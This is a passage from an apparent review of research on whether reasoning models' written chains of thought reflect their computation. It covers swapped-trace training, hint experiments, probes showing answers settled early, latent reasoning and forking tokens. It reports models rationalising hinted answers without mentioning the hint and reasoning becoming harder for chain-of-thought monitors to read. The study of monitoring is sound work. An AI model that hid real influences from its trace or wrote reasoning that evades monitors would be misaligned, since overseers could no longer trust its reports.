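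Researchers trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Some models saw only the mazes and their solutions, some also saw the correct A\* traces, and others saw correct solutions with traces taken from different mazes. On new mazes of the same type, the models trained on solutions alone solved 10%, and those trained on correct traces solved 79.9%. The models trained on swapped traces solved 83.3%, although every trace they wrote was invalid. On a more open, cave-like type of maze, the models trained on swapped traces solved 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for those trained on correct traces.

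Reinforcement learning improved the answers without making the traces more valid. The accuracy of the model trained on correct traces of cave-like mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers that came with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Valmeekam and colleagues also varied the proportion of swapped traces in the training data. Accuracy fell at first and then recovered as the proportion approached 100%, so they suggest that consistency matters more than correctness.

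It is less clear what the swapped traces did. Writing them gave the model thousands of extra positions, and the activations there may have helped solve the actual maze, as with filler tokens. The experiment did not examine activations. Valmeekam and colleagues speculate that reasoning tokens work as additions to the prompt that make a right answer more likely, whether or not a person can understand them.

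The result may also depend on the models' small size and the choice of puzzle. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up that shares two authors with the maze study and uses arithmetic word problems. In one, the number of organs in a salt marsh depends on how many manatees live there and how many organs each has. The program that generates the problems records which quantities depend on which, so it can check every step. The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters on problems of up to 15 operations and also tested them on longer ones.

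The maze study also includes a check on a pre-trained model, Qwen3-8B, which is about twenty times as large as the models trained from scratch. The table gives the share of correct answers in each case.

| Test | No traces | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar mazes, small model | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Familiar mazes, Qwen3-8B | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Unfamiliar mazes with long corridors, Qwen3-8B | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |
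| Arithmetic, up to 15 operations | 87.6% | 100.0% | 81.7% |
| Arithmetic, 20 operations | 18.0% | 83.3% | 16.5% |

In these tests, only the small maze model did better with swapped traces than with no traces. Valmeekam and colleagues describe the Qwen3-8B results as largely consistent with their main finding, and note that the model may already have learned about mazes in its original training. But Qwen3-8B did slightly better without traces than with swapped ones, and correct traces helped it a good deal on the harder mazes. These results suggest that irrelevant traces can be harmless when a model can manage without a trace, but that relevance can still matter.

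The arithmetic results also vary with problem length. The models trained on swapped traces solved nearly every problem of up to four operations, but only 20% of those with fifteen. On longer problems they did barely better than a program that always answers zero, which would be right about 15% of the time. This is roughly what we would expect from the limit on serial depth, since a model can do a short calculation within its layers but needs to write down intermediate results for a long one. However, Puduppully and colleagues did not test whether that limit explains the drop.

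They got a different result when they corrupted relevant traces. In one version, they shuffled the tokens across the first 30% of a trace's sentences, and the model learned to write a scrambled block followed by normal sentences. None of its traces was valid, yet it solved 75% of the fifteen-operation problems, compared with 25% for a model that wrote no trace. The scrambled block still contained the right names and values, so the model may have used it to store results even though no reader could have followed it.

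Training only on valid traces did not guarantee that the model would produce valid ones either. At 23 operations, 31.6% of its correct answers came with an invalid trace. Just over half of these invalid traces had no errors of form or arithmetic, and a reader could find the mistake only by comparing the trace with the problem.

Other evidence suggests that the content of a trace does matter. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports that in 601 traces that ended in wrong answers, early errors typically carried through to the end. That would be surprising if later steps did not depend on earlier ones. But the sample would have excluded most traces in which the model recovered from an early error, because those would usually end in right answers.

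*Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on a stronger model's traces can improve reasoning even when the traces end in wrong answers, and sometimes helps more than fine-tuning on correct human-written traces. This is much less surprising than the maze result, because the traces address the right problem and may contain many correct steps.

### Incomplete but informative

Barez, Wu and colleagues argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that chains of thought are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought also treated it as a way to make a model interpretable. They cite evidence that traces omit influences on the answer. Their other main objection is that a transformer computes many things in parallel, and a single line of text can follow only one of them. For example, they suggest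 that a model dividing 24 by 3 might simultaneously recall the answer as a fact, recognise the multiplication table for 8, and compute the division.

They distinguish a causal trace from a faithful one. A trace is causal if changing or removing its steps would change the answer, but a causal trace can still be unfaithful because it may omit other important steps. They also require a faithful trace to reason correctly, so a trace that accurately reported a model's mistake would be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition seems better for explaining what a model did, because an accurate explanation of a mistaken computation has to include the mistake.

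Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, agree that traces are incomplete but think people can still learn a lot from them. They argue that on sufficiently hard tasks a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and that by default humans can understand what it writes there. The first claim follows from the architecture, but the second relies on habits that models pick up from human text, and Korbak and colleagues accept that more reinforcement learning could weaken these. They therefore disagree with Levy and colleagues mostly about how often the words keep their ordinary meaning, which the Catalan example can't settle.

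They also compare traces with activations. Typical reinforcement learning doesn't grade either directly, but shapes both through their contribution to the answer. Like a trace, the activations at one layer don't represent the whole computation, but researchers can still learn from them. Macar and colleagues go further and treat the trace as having the same role in a reasoning model that activations have in a single forward pass.

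This seems a better starting point than asking whether a trace faithfully describes the computation. Researchers ask what an activation represents, not whether it describes the computation it belongs to, and they can apply Harding's three criteria to written tokens too. For example, if later steps rely on the 20 that the model wrote early in its trace on 66666, replacing it with 24 should change those steps.

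But the comparison does not justify studying the words alone, because the network has already done a great deal of computation on the prompt before it writes anything, and later passes can read the results from the cache. Models could be trained to write everything down, but Levy and colleagues point out that the same tokens would then have to hold the information needed for the next steps and also describe the steps themselves, and the best text for one purpose may be poor for the other.

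The alternative is to develop better tools for studying internal states. Barez and colleagues propose identifying the activations associated with each written step, then swapping or removing them to see whether the answer changes. They acknowledge that current tools of this kind need a lot of computing power, may not scale to larger models, and produce results that even experts find hard to interpret. An average-length trace in Bogdan and colleagues' sample involves about a billion numbers, so researchers would probably still have to read the words to decide which activations to examine.

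## How much of the computation passes through the written trace?

Anything in a prompt can affect a reasoning model's answer in two ways. It can change what the model writes, which can then change the answer, or it can act through activations alone, because later forward passes use cached vectors as well as the written words. To find out how much influence passes through the trace, researchers add something to the prompt and check whether it appears in the trace, remove the trace, or try to decode the answer from activations before the model writes it.

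### Influences that the trace leaves out

In a hint experiment, researchers ask a model the same multiple-choice question twice, once on its own and once with a hint in the prompt that favours one option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether the trace mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues ran an early version in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, which were not reasoning models but could write out their steps. As Barez and colleagues describe it, Turpin's team reordered the options in the prompt so that the right one was always in the same position, such as B. The models often followed the pattern, even when it led to wrong answers, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. Their written reasoning supported whichever option they had picked and never mentioned the order.

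Chen and colleagues ran the experiment on reasoning models in 2025, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which a model received a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that gave a cosine as 0.8 and used it to reach 4. Analysis of its activations indicated that it had worked backwards and written 0.8 because that value led to 4.

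Newer models mention hints more often, at least on some measures. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested twelve openly available reasoning models on 498 questions, using the same six kinds of hint, always in favour of a wrong option. One kind moved that option to the top of the list. The other five were statements, for example that a Stanford professor believed the option was right. These five changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found that the trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of this variation, since two models with 32 billion parameters had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

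DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the figure Chen and colleagues reported for it. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a possible update to the model, and a broader standard for acknowledgment may explain the gap. The standard has a large effect. Young also classified the same traces with a program that searched for telltale phrases and passed unclear cases to a panel of three models. The table gives the share of traces classified as acknowledging the hint under each method.

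| Content of the hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes it is right | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata gives it as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |
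| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The methods disagree most about the hint that gives a professor's opinion. The phrase search accepted any trace that referred to the opinion, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the reasoning depended on it. A model can mention the professor and then argue for the same option on other grounds, so the rate depends on whether one counts any mention or only an accurate account of what the hint did. The selection of cases is also somewhat noisy. Young compared single runs at a temperature of zero, and a few answers may have switched because the prompt was worded differently, regardless of what the hint said.

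Whether a model acknowledges a hint in its written trace also depends on the kind of hint. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Perhaps there is less to remark on when a hint is helpful, because the model's own working would support the same answer anyway.

### What a missing mention shows

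A trace is incomplete if it doesn't mention a hint that changed the answer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that many researchers also call such a trace unfaithful. They argue that any account in words must leave out most of a network's computation, and that the model may still have used the steps the trace does include.

They worked mainly with three small models that are not reasoning models, and found that at least 80% of the traces that switched to a hinted answer left the hint out. They then tried sampling more traces. For each question they generated 128, kept the ones that ended in the hinted answer, and estimated the chance that at least one trace out of k would mention the hint. If c of the n remaining traces mention it, the estimate is

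1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k traces from n. With a professor's opinion as the hint, the figure for Google's Gemma 3 4B came close to 0.9 at k = 16. Two Llama models stayed below 0.5. When the hint was in metadata, or consisted of black squares beside the favoured options, extra samples made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness: the professor's opinion shapes the reasoning throughout, but a given trace may not include it.

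This is weak evidence. If every trace had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in sixteen would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.89. That result would be the same whether the hint shaped the wording of the other 87% of traces or affected the answer without affecting the words at all. It also doesn't help someone who has only one trace to read, since that trace would still have only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint.

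Their better evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates the two routes by mixing prompts and traces. Let p(prompt, trace) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer after a particular prompt and trace. A plain trace is one that the model wrote without the hint, and a hinted trace is one that it wrote with the hint but without mentioning it. Then:

direct effect = p(hinted prompt, plain trace) − p(plain prompt, plain trace)

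indirect effect = p(plain prompt, hinted trace) − p(plain prompt, plain trace)

Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.1 with a plain prompt and a plain trace, 0.3 with a hinted prompt and a plain trace, and 0.5 with a plain prompt and a hinted trace. The direct effect of the hint would be 0.2, and the indirect effect, which passes through the words of the trace, would be 0.4.

For the professor hint, the indirect effect differed reliably from zero in all three small models on all three sets of questions, so a hint that the model never mentioned still acted partly through what it wrote. The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect when metadata gave the answer outright, and generally smaller for the black squares. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that a model told the answer outright tends to write a justification for it afterwards, while a subtler hint has to act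 through the reasoning.

In Qwen-3-32B, the only reasoning model tested, the metadata hint had a negative indirect effect, so the trace made the hinted answer less likely. If this result holds up, the trace and the activations had opposite effects on the hinted answer.

Some of these traces may have mentioned the hint after all, because the model that checked for mentions detected only 31% of them. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their other tests on traces that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

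### Nudged reasoning

Macar and colleagues followed the indirect route sentence by sentence in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model. They asked it general-knowledge and academic questions, each 100 times with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong option and 100 times without the hint. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised that option's share of the answers by more than ten percentage points. For each question, they hand-picked a trace that ended in the hinted answer but did not mention the hint.

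They then copied the first sentence of the trace into a prompt that contained the question but no hint, and had the model continue from there 100 times. They did the same with the first two sentences, then the first three, and so on to the end of the trace. The model recomputes every cached activation vector from text without the hint, so the hint can influence the continuations only through the wording of the copied sentences.

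The hinted answer became more common as they moved more sentences, usually by small amounts, with no sudden jump at any one sentence. Some of this rise is inevitable, because every trace in the sample ended in the hinted answer, and a model given nearly all of a trace is likely to reach the same answer. Unhinted traces that happened to reach the same wrong answer would make a useful comparison, since they might show a similar curve. But the experiment counts against two other accounts of what a hint does. If the hint had produced blatantly bad reasoning, the unhinted model should have corrected it immediately. The curve should have jumped at a single step if the hint had worked by distorting that step.

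Hints also made the model reconsider less often. Across all the traces that Macar and colleagues collected, the token "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint.

They call this nudged reasoning. A model makes many small choices in a trace, such as which fact to recall, how to present it, and whether to go back and check. A hint slightly shifts each choice. Suppose the prompt for the problem about 66666 said that a professor thought the answer was 20. The model would multiply five digits by four, get 20, and perhaps stop there, whereas without the hint it would more often bring up the leading zero or convert to decimal. The hint would have made the model less likely to check its answer, but each sentence it wrote would be an ordinary step that it might have written anyway.

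Researchers can find that influence by comparing many traces written with the hint to many written without it and seeing which choices became more or less common. They could not find it by reading the one trace. A cause can therefore act through a trace that doesn't mention it, and researchers can study how it does so without relying on the model to report it, but they need to know what to vary. In a hint experiment they add the hint themselves, whereas a model in ordinary use might be responding to something in the prompt that nobody has thought to change.

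### Answers settled early

Even without a planted hint, the model may be on course for a particular answer well before the text gives any sign of it. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared three ways to predict a model's final answer from an unfinished trace:

- A probe reads activations from all the positions so far. Boppana and colleagues trained it on traces cut off at random points. (Simpler probes that read one position at a time did little better than chance.)
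- Forced answering cuts the trace short and makes the model choose an option immediately.
- A monitor, in this case Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads only the text. It names the option that the model has settled on, or reports that the text does not yet show one.

They applied these methods to DeepSeek-R1 and to GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. On MMLU-Redux, a broad set of questions that mostly test recall, the probe and forced answering were highly accurate from the start of the trace, and the monitor matched them only later. On GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, all three began near chance and improved at similar rates.

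Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model keeps writing as though it were still working out an answer that its activations already strongly favour. They measure this as the average difference between the slopes of the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy over a trace. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between benchmarks was smaller for GPT-OSS-120B, which scored 0.435 and 0.227. Because the measure compares slopes, it would be zero if the probe stayed ahead of the monitor by a constant margin, so a low score does not guarantee that the text reveals the answer as early as the activations do.

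Model size mattered in much the same way as question difficulty. Boppana and colleagues also ran the test on MMLU-Redux with smaller models, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. The probe did worse at the start of their traces, and its lead over the monitor was smaller. Smaller models may have to work out answers that a large model can recall from memory.

One of the easy questions asked what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe gave the eventual answer a probability of over 90% before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times. Another question asked what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe's probability for the Python 2 answer rose to 90%, but at step 38 the model turned to the difference between the two versions, and both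 the text and the probe switched to another option.

Signs of reconsideration, such as backtracking or a sudden realisation, seem to be informative about the computation. On MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1 produced 0.045 of them per step in ordinary traces and 0.020 in traces where the probe stayed above 90% confidence throughout. The difference is clear, but it hardly supports the claim in the paper's abstract that these signs occur "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large shifts. They also did not consistently coincide with particular shifts. In DeepSeek-R1's traces, they tended to follow a shift on MMLU-Redux but not on GPQA-Diamond, and in GPT-OSS-120B's traces they tended to precede one.

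The word "performative" suggests pretence, which these experiments can't establish. A person who is 90% sure of an answer may still go through the options to check it, without pretending. Also, the monitor could only report an answer once the text committed to one, so part of the gap comes from how late models state their conclusions.

The experiments do show that the later text usually doesn't change the answer. When Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence, they saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of the accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% saved half the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. The abstract gives different savings, 80% and 30% respectively. The lost 3% presumably includes questions like the one about Python, where the model would have changed its answer if it had continued.

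### Traces that the answer needs

The model could have given the same answer without writing the trace about the New World Order. On other questions, it would fail, or fail more often, if it could not write a trace. An explanation of an answer has to cover what the trace contributed if the model needed it, and can otherwise leave out most of the trace.

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measure how much each step in a trace changes the probability of the answer the trace finally reached. They estimate this probability from 50 fresh continuations at each point, and they call a step consequential if it makes a lasting difference of more than 0.1. In one experiment, they gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 personal anecdotes in which readers broadly agreed that the writer had behaved badly. When the prompt contained no cue about the verdict, 58% of the traces had at least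 one consequential step. When the prompt included a cue that the writer was not in the wrong, the model agreed with the cue 95% of the time, and only 15% of the traces had a consequential step.

When the prompt contained the cue, the model had usually settled on its answer before writing anything. Even the steps that mentioned the cue often had no effect on the answer. A trace in which no step affected the answer would still pass a hint experiment if the model acknowledged the cue's influence.

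However, the answer may still depend on a trace that has no consequential steps. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that reliably evaluates a logical expression. In every continuation, the model works out the same parts of the expression and reaches the same result, so no single step changes the probability of that result. If the model had to answer without working out any of those parts, it might well get the answer wrong. Resampling cannot reveal this, because the model can write the missing step again. To test whether the answer depends on the trace, researchers have to stop the model from writing it. Du and colleagues often found a high chance of the right answer at the first step, but for the same reason, this doesn't mean that the model could have skipped the rest.

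Zaman and Srivastava withheld the trace by replacing it with three dots, then checked whether the answer changed. They looked only at traces that did not mention a hint. In many settings more than 20% of the answers changed, and in one small model 60% changed when the hint consisted of black squares. In larger models up to 72% changed with the black squares, but close to none changed in most cases where metadata had revealed the answer.

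In one test, researchers remove the trace and count it as faithful if the answer changes, which measures whether the answer needed the trace. In another, they train the model to forget one written step and then ask the question again without a trace. They can use this second test only where the model gives the same answer with and without a trace, so every trace that passes is one the answer didn't need. The step may still match something the network does internally. A trace can therefore be informative even if the answer doesn't depend on it, much as a person can accurately explain a familiar sum even though they got the answer from memory.

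A model can also need its trace as a whole without using everything written in it. Barez and colleagues give the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle with shorter sides of 5 and 12. A model might write that the third side is 16, when it is really 13, and a few lines later add 13 without comment to get the correct perimeter of 30. The 13 must have come from some computation that the text does not record. Barez and colleagues report that such silent corrections are common in multi-step mathematics.

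Researchers can estimate how many questions need a written trace by testing models that answer without one. Pan and colleagues cite Sprague and others' analysis of 20 benchmarks, in which written reasoning helped greatly with mathematics and symbolic logic but much less elsewhere, and sometimes hurt performance. The benefit was often negligible on MMLU, the benchmark from which MMLU-Redux derives, which fits the early answers that Boppana and colleagues found.

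Math problems also vary in whether they need a written trace. Claude Opus 4.5 solved nearly half of Redwood Research's competition problems with no written reasoning. It solved a few more with filler tokens, so those needed only extra positions to compute at, not particular words. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* had already shown that transformers can be trained to use filler on problems they fail without it, but older general-purpose models got no benefit from filler on common benchmarks. The share of answers that need a trace may therefore be falling as models improve, at least for problems of a fixed difficulty. It won't necessarily fall for the problems people give the newest models, because those get harder too.

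### Reasoning without words

In latent reasoning models, intermediate steps do not pass through words at all. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, studied two designs, Coconut and CODI. Where an ordinary model draws a token and reads it back, Coconut feeds the final-layer vector straight back in. CODI first puts it through a small additional network. If hₜ is the final-layer vector at position t and xₜ₊₁ is the next input, then:

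ordinary model: xₜ₊₁ = vector of a token drawn from the probabilities that hₜ gives

Coconut: xₜ₊₁ = hₜ

CODI: xₜ₊₁ = MLP(hₜ)

A special marker starts the latent steps, and another returns the model to ordinary writing. Like a written token, a latent step feeds a result back to the first layer, so it adds serial depth. It can carry far more information than a token, but it leaves no text to read. It also involves no random draw, so gradients can pass through it.

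Coconut and CODI both learn from written solutions. Coconut starts as a model that writes its reasoning, and training replaces the written steps with latent ones stage by stage. CODI learns written and latent reasoning at the same time, and training pushes the activations at a key token to match between the two. Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied both methods, with six latent steps each, to GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B, which are very small by current standards.

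They first tested whether the models needed those steps. On two sets of logic puzzles, they stopped the latent reasoning after zero to five of its six steps, and the models almost always gave the same answer as they did after all six, usually even with zero steps. Models that wrote out their reasoning needed between 47% and 98% of it before their answers stopped changing. Earlier researchers had proposed that Coconut solves these puzzles by exploring many paths in parallel in its latent steps. That is hard to maintain if the model does equally well without those steps, although it might still do some kind of search while it reads the prompt.

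The improvement seen with latent reasoning on these logic puzzles apparently came from training on worked solutions, not from the latent steps themselves. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained further models that could answer immediately, reason in writing or reason in latent steps, so that all three modes had the same training data. On the puzzles, latent reasoning then did no better than an immediate answer, to within 0.4 percentage points.

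Results on arithmetic word problems were more mixed. The models trained only for latent reasoning did need some of their steps. Among the models with three modes, however, latent steps improved on an immediate answer in only two of four cases, by 0.9 and 5.9 points. Written reasoning beat latent reasoning in all four, by 3.5 to 29.3 points. So even for arithmetic, the latent steps may contribute less than the early-stopping test suggests.

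Dilgren and Wiegreffe then looked for worked solutions in the latent steps of the models that needed those steps. In one problem, Carmen solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, then 30 + 40 = 70. They decoded each latent vector as if the model were about to write a token, kept the ten tokens that scored highest, and found 30, 40 and 70 among them in the right order.

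Across all problems, the search found a complete correct solution for 65–93% of the answers that the models got right and 24–36% of those they got wrong. It found solutions taken from unrelated problems at most 8% of the time, so ten tokens per step are not enough to find just any solution. In these tests, the search could also take numbers from the question. When it could not, the rate for right answers was 65% in one of the four models but only 8–17% in the others, which mostly encoded results and not the numbers used to compute them.

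This search requires knowing the solution beforehand. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also tried to recover the steps the model actually took, right or wrong. They took the leading number at each latent step, listed the calculations that could have produced it, and tested each candidate by changing a number in the prompt. For example, if the prompt said Carmen had solved nine sudokus, the 40 should become 45. In the GPT-2 version of Coconut, they recovered a full chain of steps for 93% of right answers when each step had to pass at least one of three tests, and for 67% when each had to pass all three. They recovered chains far less often for wrong answers, where the model seemed to skip steps.

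Latent reasoning may not stay this easy to decode. Both designs learned from human-readable solutions, and the Llama version of Coconut already yielded far fewer verified chains than the GPT-2 version. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the method may fail on models that learn latent reasoning with less exposure to such solutions. The written reasoning of large models may also be getting harder to follow. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.

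Dilgren and Wiegreffe also avoid claiming that the models use the decoded solutions. If changing the number of sudokus in Carmen's problem changes the 40 to 45, that latent step depends on the prompt, but the final answer may not depend on that step. Testing this would require changing the latent vector itself from one that favours 40 to one that favours 45, and seeing whether the answer moves from 70 to 75.

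## How large should the units of an explanation be?

A step-by-step explanation has to divide the trace into steps. Bogdan and colleagues published the first 74 sentences of the trace on 66666, numbered from 0, and the table shows five ways to divide them.

| Unit | Example from the trace | What it shows | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | "Alternatively", at the start of sentence 13 | The exact point where the text could have gone another way | What the surrounding words are for |
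| Sentence | Sentence 13, which proposes converting to decimal | A step that a reader can follow | Which word settled the choice, and what larger task the step belongs to |
| Paragraph | Sentences 34–41, from a formula to the answer 19 | A result together with its working | Which part of the working mattered |
| Episode | Sentences 42–63, which check the answer | What a repeated calculation is for | Whether the checking changed anything |
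| Strategy | Converting to decimal, as opposed to counting four binary digits for every base-16 digit | Why the model answered 19 and not 20 | Mistakes and corrections along the way |

### Forking tokens

A reasoning model makes its random choices one token at a time, so two runs that end differently must first differ at some token. Bogdan and colleagues list five sentences that the model wrote in other runs in place of sentence 13. Three of them begin "Let me try converting the". Two of those continue with "number" and led to the right answer, while the third continues with "first few digits" and led to a wrong one. Five runs are weak evidence, but they illustrate how a choice of strategy might depend on one word in the middle of a sentence.

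Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for such words systematically. They define a forking token as one that leads to a very different outcome if the model draws a likely alternative in its place. They first had GPT-3.5 write an answer by always taking the likeliest token. At each position, they then tried every token with a probability of at least 5%, sampled 30 continuations from it, and recorded the final answers. The distribution of answers at position t is

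oₜ = Σ p(w) × oₜ,w

where p(w) is the probability of drawing token w there, oₜ,w is the distribution of answers after w, and the sum covers all the tokens they tried. A sudden, lasting change in oₜ marks a fork. In one question about an actress, the right answer led until GPT-3.5 wrote the first name "Mia" instead of "Robin", after which a wrong answer took over almost completely. Across seven tasks, the share of questions with at least one such change ranged from none, for a puzzle about coin flips, to 63%, for joining the last letters of names.

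An estimate from 30 continuations is noisy. If half of all continuations end in a certain answer, the estimate will typically be off by about nine percentage points. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) used 200 continuations on each of 100 questions, and 1,000 on two of them, with two 8-billion-parameter models. Most of the variation from one token to the next turned out to be sampling noise. Apart from that noise, the distribution of answers hardly changed over long stretches, which were separated by a few sharp forks. An AI agent did the research for *Forking Fast* and wrote its first draft under human direction.

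Some of GPT-3.5's forks were at punctuation marks. In a word problem about electricity, the leading answer was $3,528 if the model sampled an opening bracket and $504 if it sampled "by", although the bracket only introduced an inessential note. *NEMI 2025 Notes* (2025), a blog post about a workshop, claims that reasoning models depend heavily on punctuation and on expressions that mean something different to the model than to a person. These forks don't establish that claim, because "by" often introduces a calculation, as in "by multiplying", so ordinary grammar could explain why it changes the text that follows. The blog's author analysed only whole sentences and took the point about punctuation from Bigelow's work.

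The same goes for "Wait". People say it when they are about to reconsider, and reconsidering can change an answer, so a large effect would be unsurprising. A better test would insert either "Wait" or a phrase with the same meaning, such as "Hold on", at the same point in a trace and compare the resulting answers. If the answers differed a great deal, the word's ordinary meaning could not explain the effect.

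### Cheaper ways to rank tokens

Resampling at every token took about a million tokens per GPT-3.5 answer, even though the answers were short, so researchers have tried to identify important tokens from a single run.

One signal is entropy, which measures how undecided the model is about the next token:

H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the probability of token j. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, calculated the entropy for over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote in response to competition mathematics problems. Over half had an entropy below 0.01, and 20% were above 0.672. Words such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose" had high entropy, while tokens that finish a word or a formula had low entropy.

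Wang and colleagues call the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy forking tokens, but entropy measures uncertainty about the next token, not about the answer. A model might be undecided between "so" and "thus" and reach the same answer either way. They found that lowering the temperature at forking tokens hurt accuracy much more than lowering it at all the others. Some of that difference was inevitable, because a lower temperature hardly affects a choice that is already nearly certain. More impressively, reinforcement learning that updated the model only on the top 20% of tokens worked about as well as updating on all of them for an 8-billion-parameter model, and better for larger models. This suggests that those tokens matter a lot as a group, but it doesn't identify which of them change the answer in a given trace.

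Another signal is how late in its layers the model settles on a token. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, used the logit lens to get a next-token distribution at every layer. They compared each one with the final distribution using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. A token settles at the first layer where the divergence is 0.5 or less, and it counts as deep if that layer is in roughly the last 15% (layer 31 or later in a 36-layer model). In their example, words such as "and" and "is" settled early, and numbers after an equals sign settled late.

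Traces with a larger share of deep tokens were more often right. The correlation averaged 0.687 over 32 combinations of model and benchmark, but Chen and colleagues sorted the traces into five groups and correlated the group averages, which removes most of the variation between individual traces. A measure of the model's confidence in its next token did nearly as well, at 0.605. The correlation also concerns the share of deep tokens in a whole trace, so even a perfect one would not show that any particular deep token is important.

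Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026), in *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, compared depth with a third signal, the statistical dependence between the activations at each token and a representation of the correct answer. In three reasoning models, including the one that wrote the trace on 66666, they identified the tokens where this dependence was unusually high, which they call peaks. Depending on the model and task, 63–94% of the peaks were also deep tokens. Since 46–76% of all tokens were deep, much of this overlap would have occurred by chance, but they take it as decisive evidence that peaks lie within the deep tokens.

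The two rankings also favour different words. Peaks were mostly words like "So", "Wait" and "First", whereas the deep tokens were mostly spaces, punctuation and words like "the", perhaps only because those are common. The peaks are also unstable. When Yauw and colleagues changed one setting of the measure, peaks moved from punctuation to words like "So" and "Let". When they ran the same mathematics problems three times, on average only 9–28% of the peak tokens found in any run were peaks in all three. None of this tested whether replacing a token changed the answer, so it would be premature to treat either ranking as a list of the tokens that matter.

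### Sentences and their functions

Bogdan and Macar argue that a sentence is a plausible logical unit because it often states a single proposition. They also argue that a trace has 10 to 30 times fewer sentences than tokens. In the 20 traces that Bogdan and colleagues studied, a sentence averaged about 29 tokens. Resampling an average trace 100 times at every token would require nearly 900 million generated tokens, compared with about 30 million for resampling it 100 times at every sentence.

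Many sentences in the trace on 66666 state one proposition, such as the value of 2¹⁸. Others state several or none. Sentence 22 contains calculations of three powers of 16, and sentence 12 contains a doubt and two suggested checks, converting the number and looking for a leading zero. Sentence 18 is only "So, the number is:". Bogdan and Macar recommend sentences as a reasonable starting point and think better ways to divide a trace may follow.

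Bogdan and colleagues also sorted sentences by function into eight categories: setting up the problem, planning, recalling facts, calculating, managing uncertainty (which includes backtracking), consolidating results, checking, and stating the final answer. Calculation was the most common, at 32.7% of sentences, followed by recalling facts at 20.1%, planning at 15.5% and managing uncertainty at 14.0%. Researchers can use these categories to study which kinds of step affect the answer most.

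But the labels came from GPT-4o, which was given the problem and the trace but not the model's activations. Some labels are doubtful even as descriptions of the text. GPT-4o labelled sentence 66 as planning, though the sentence contains no plan and only offers leading zeros as a possible explanation for the conflict between 19 and 20. A label can also miss a sentence's purpose. Sentences 24 and 51 both multiply 6 by 4,096 and are both labelled as calculation, but sentence 24 is part of working out the decimal value and sentence 51 is part of checking it.

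The probe that recovered these labels from last-layer activations offers some support for them. But those activations directly determine the next word, so the probe may have learned to recognise the wording of each kind of sentence rather than a difference in what the network was doing.

### Episodes and strategies

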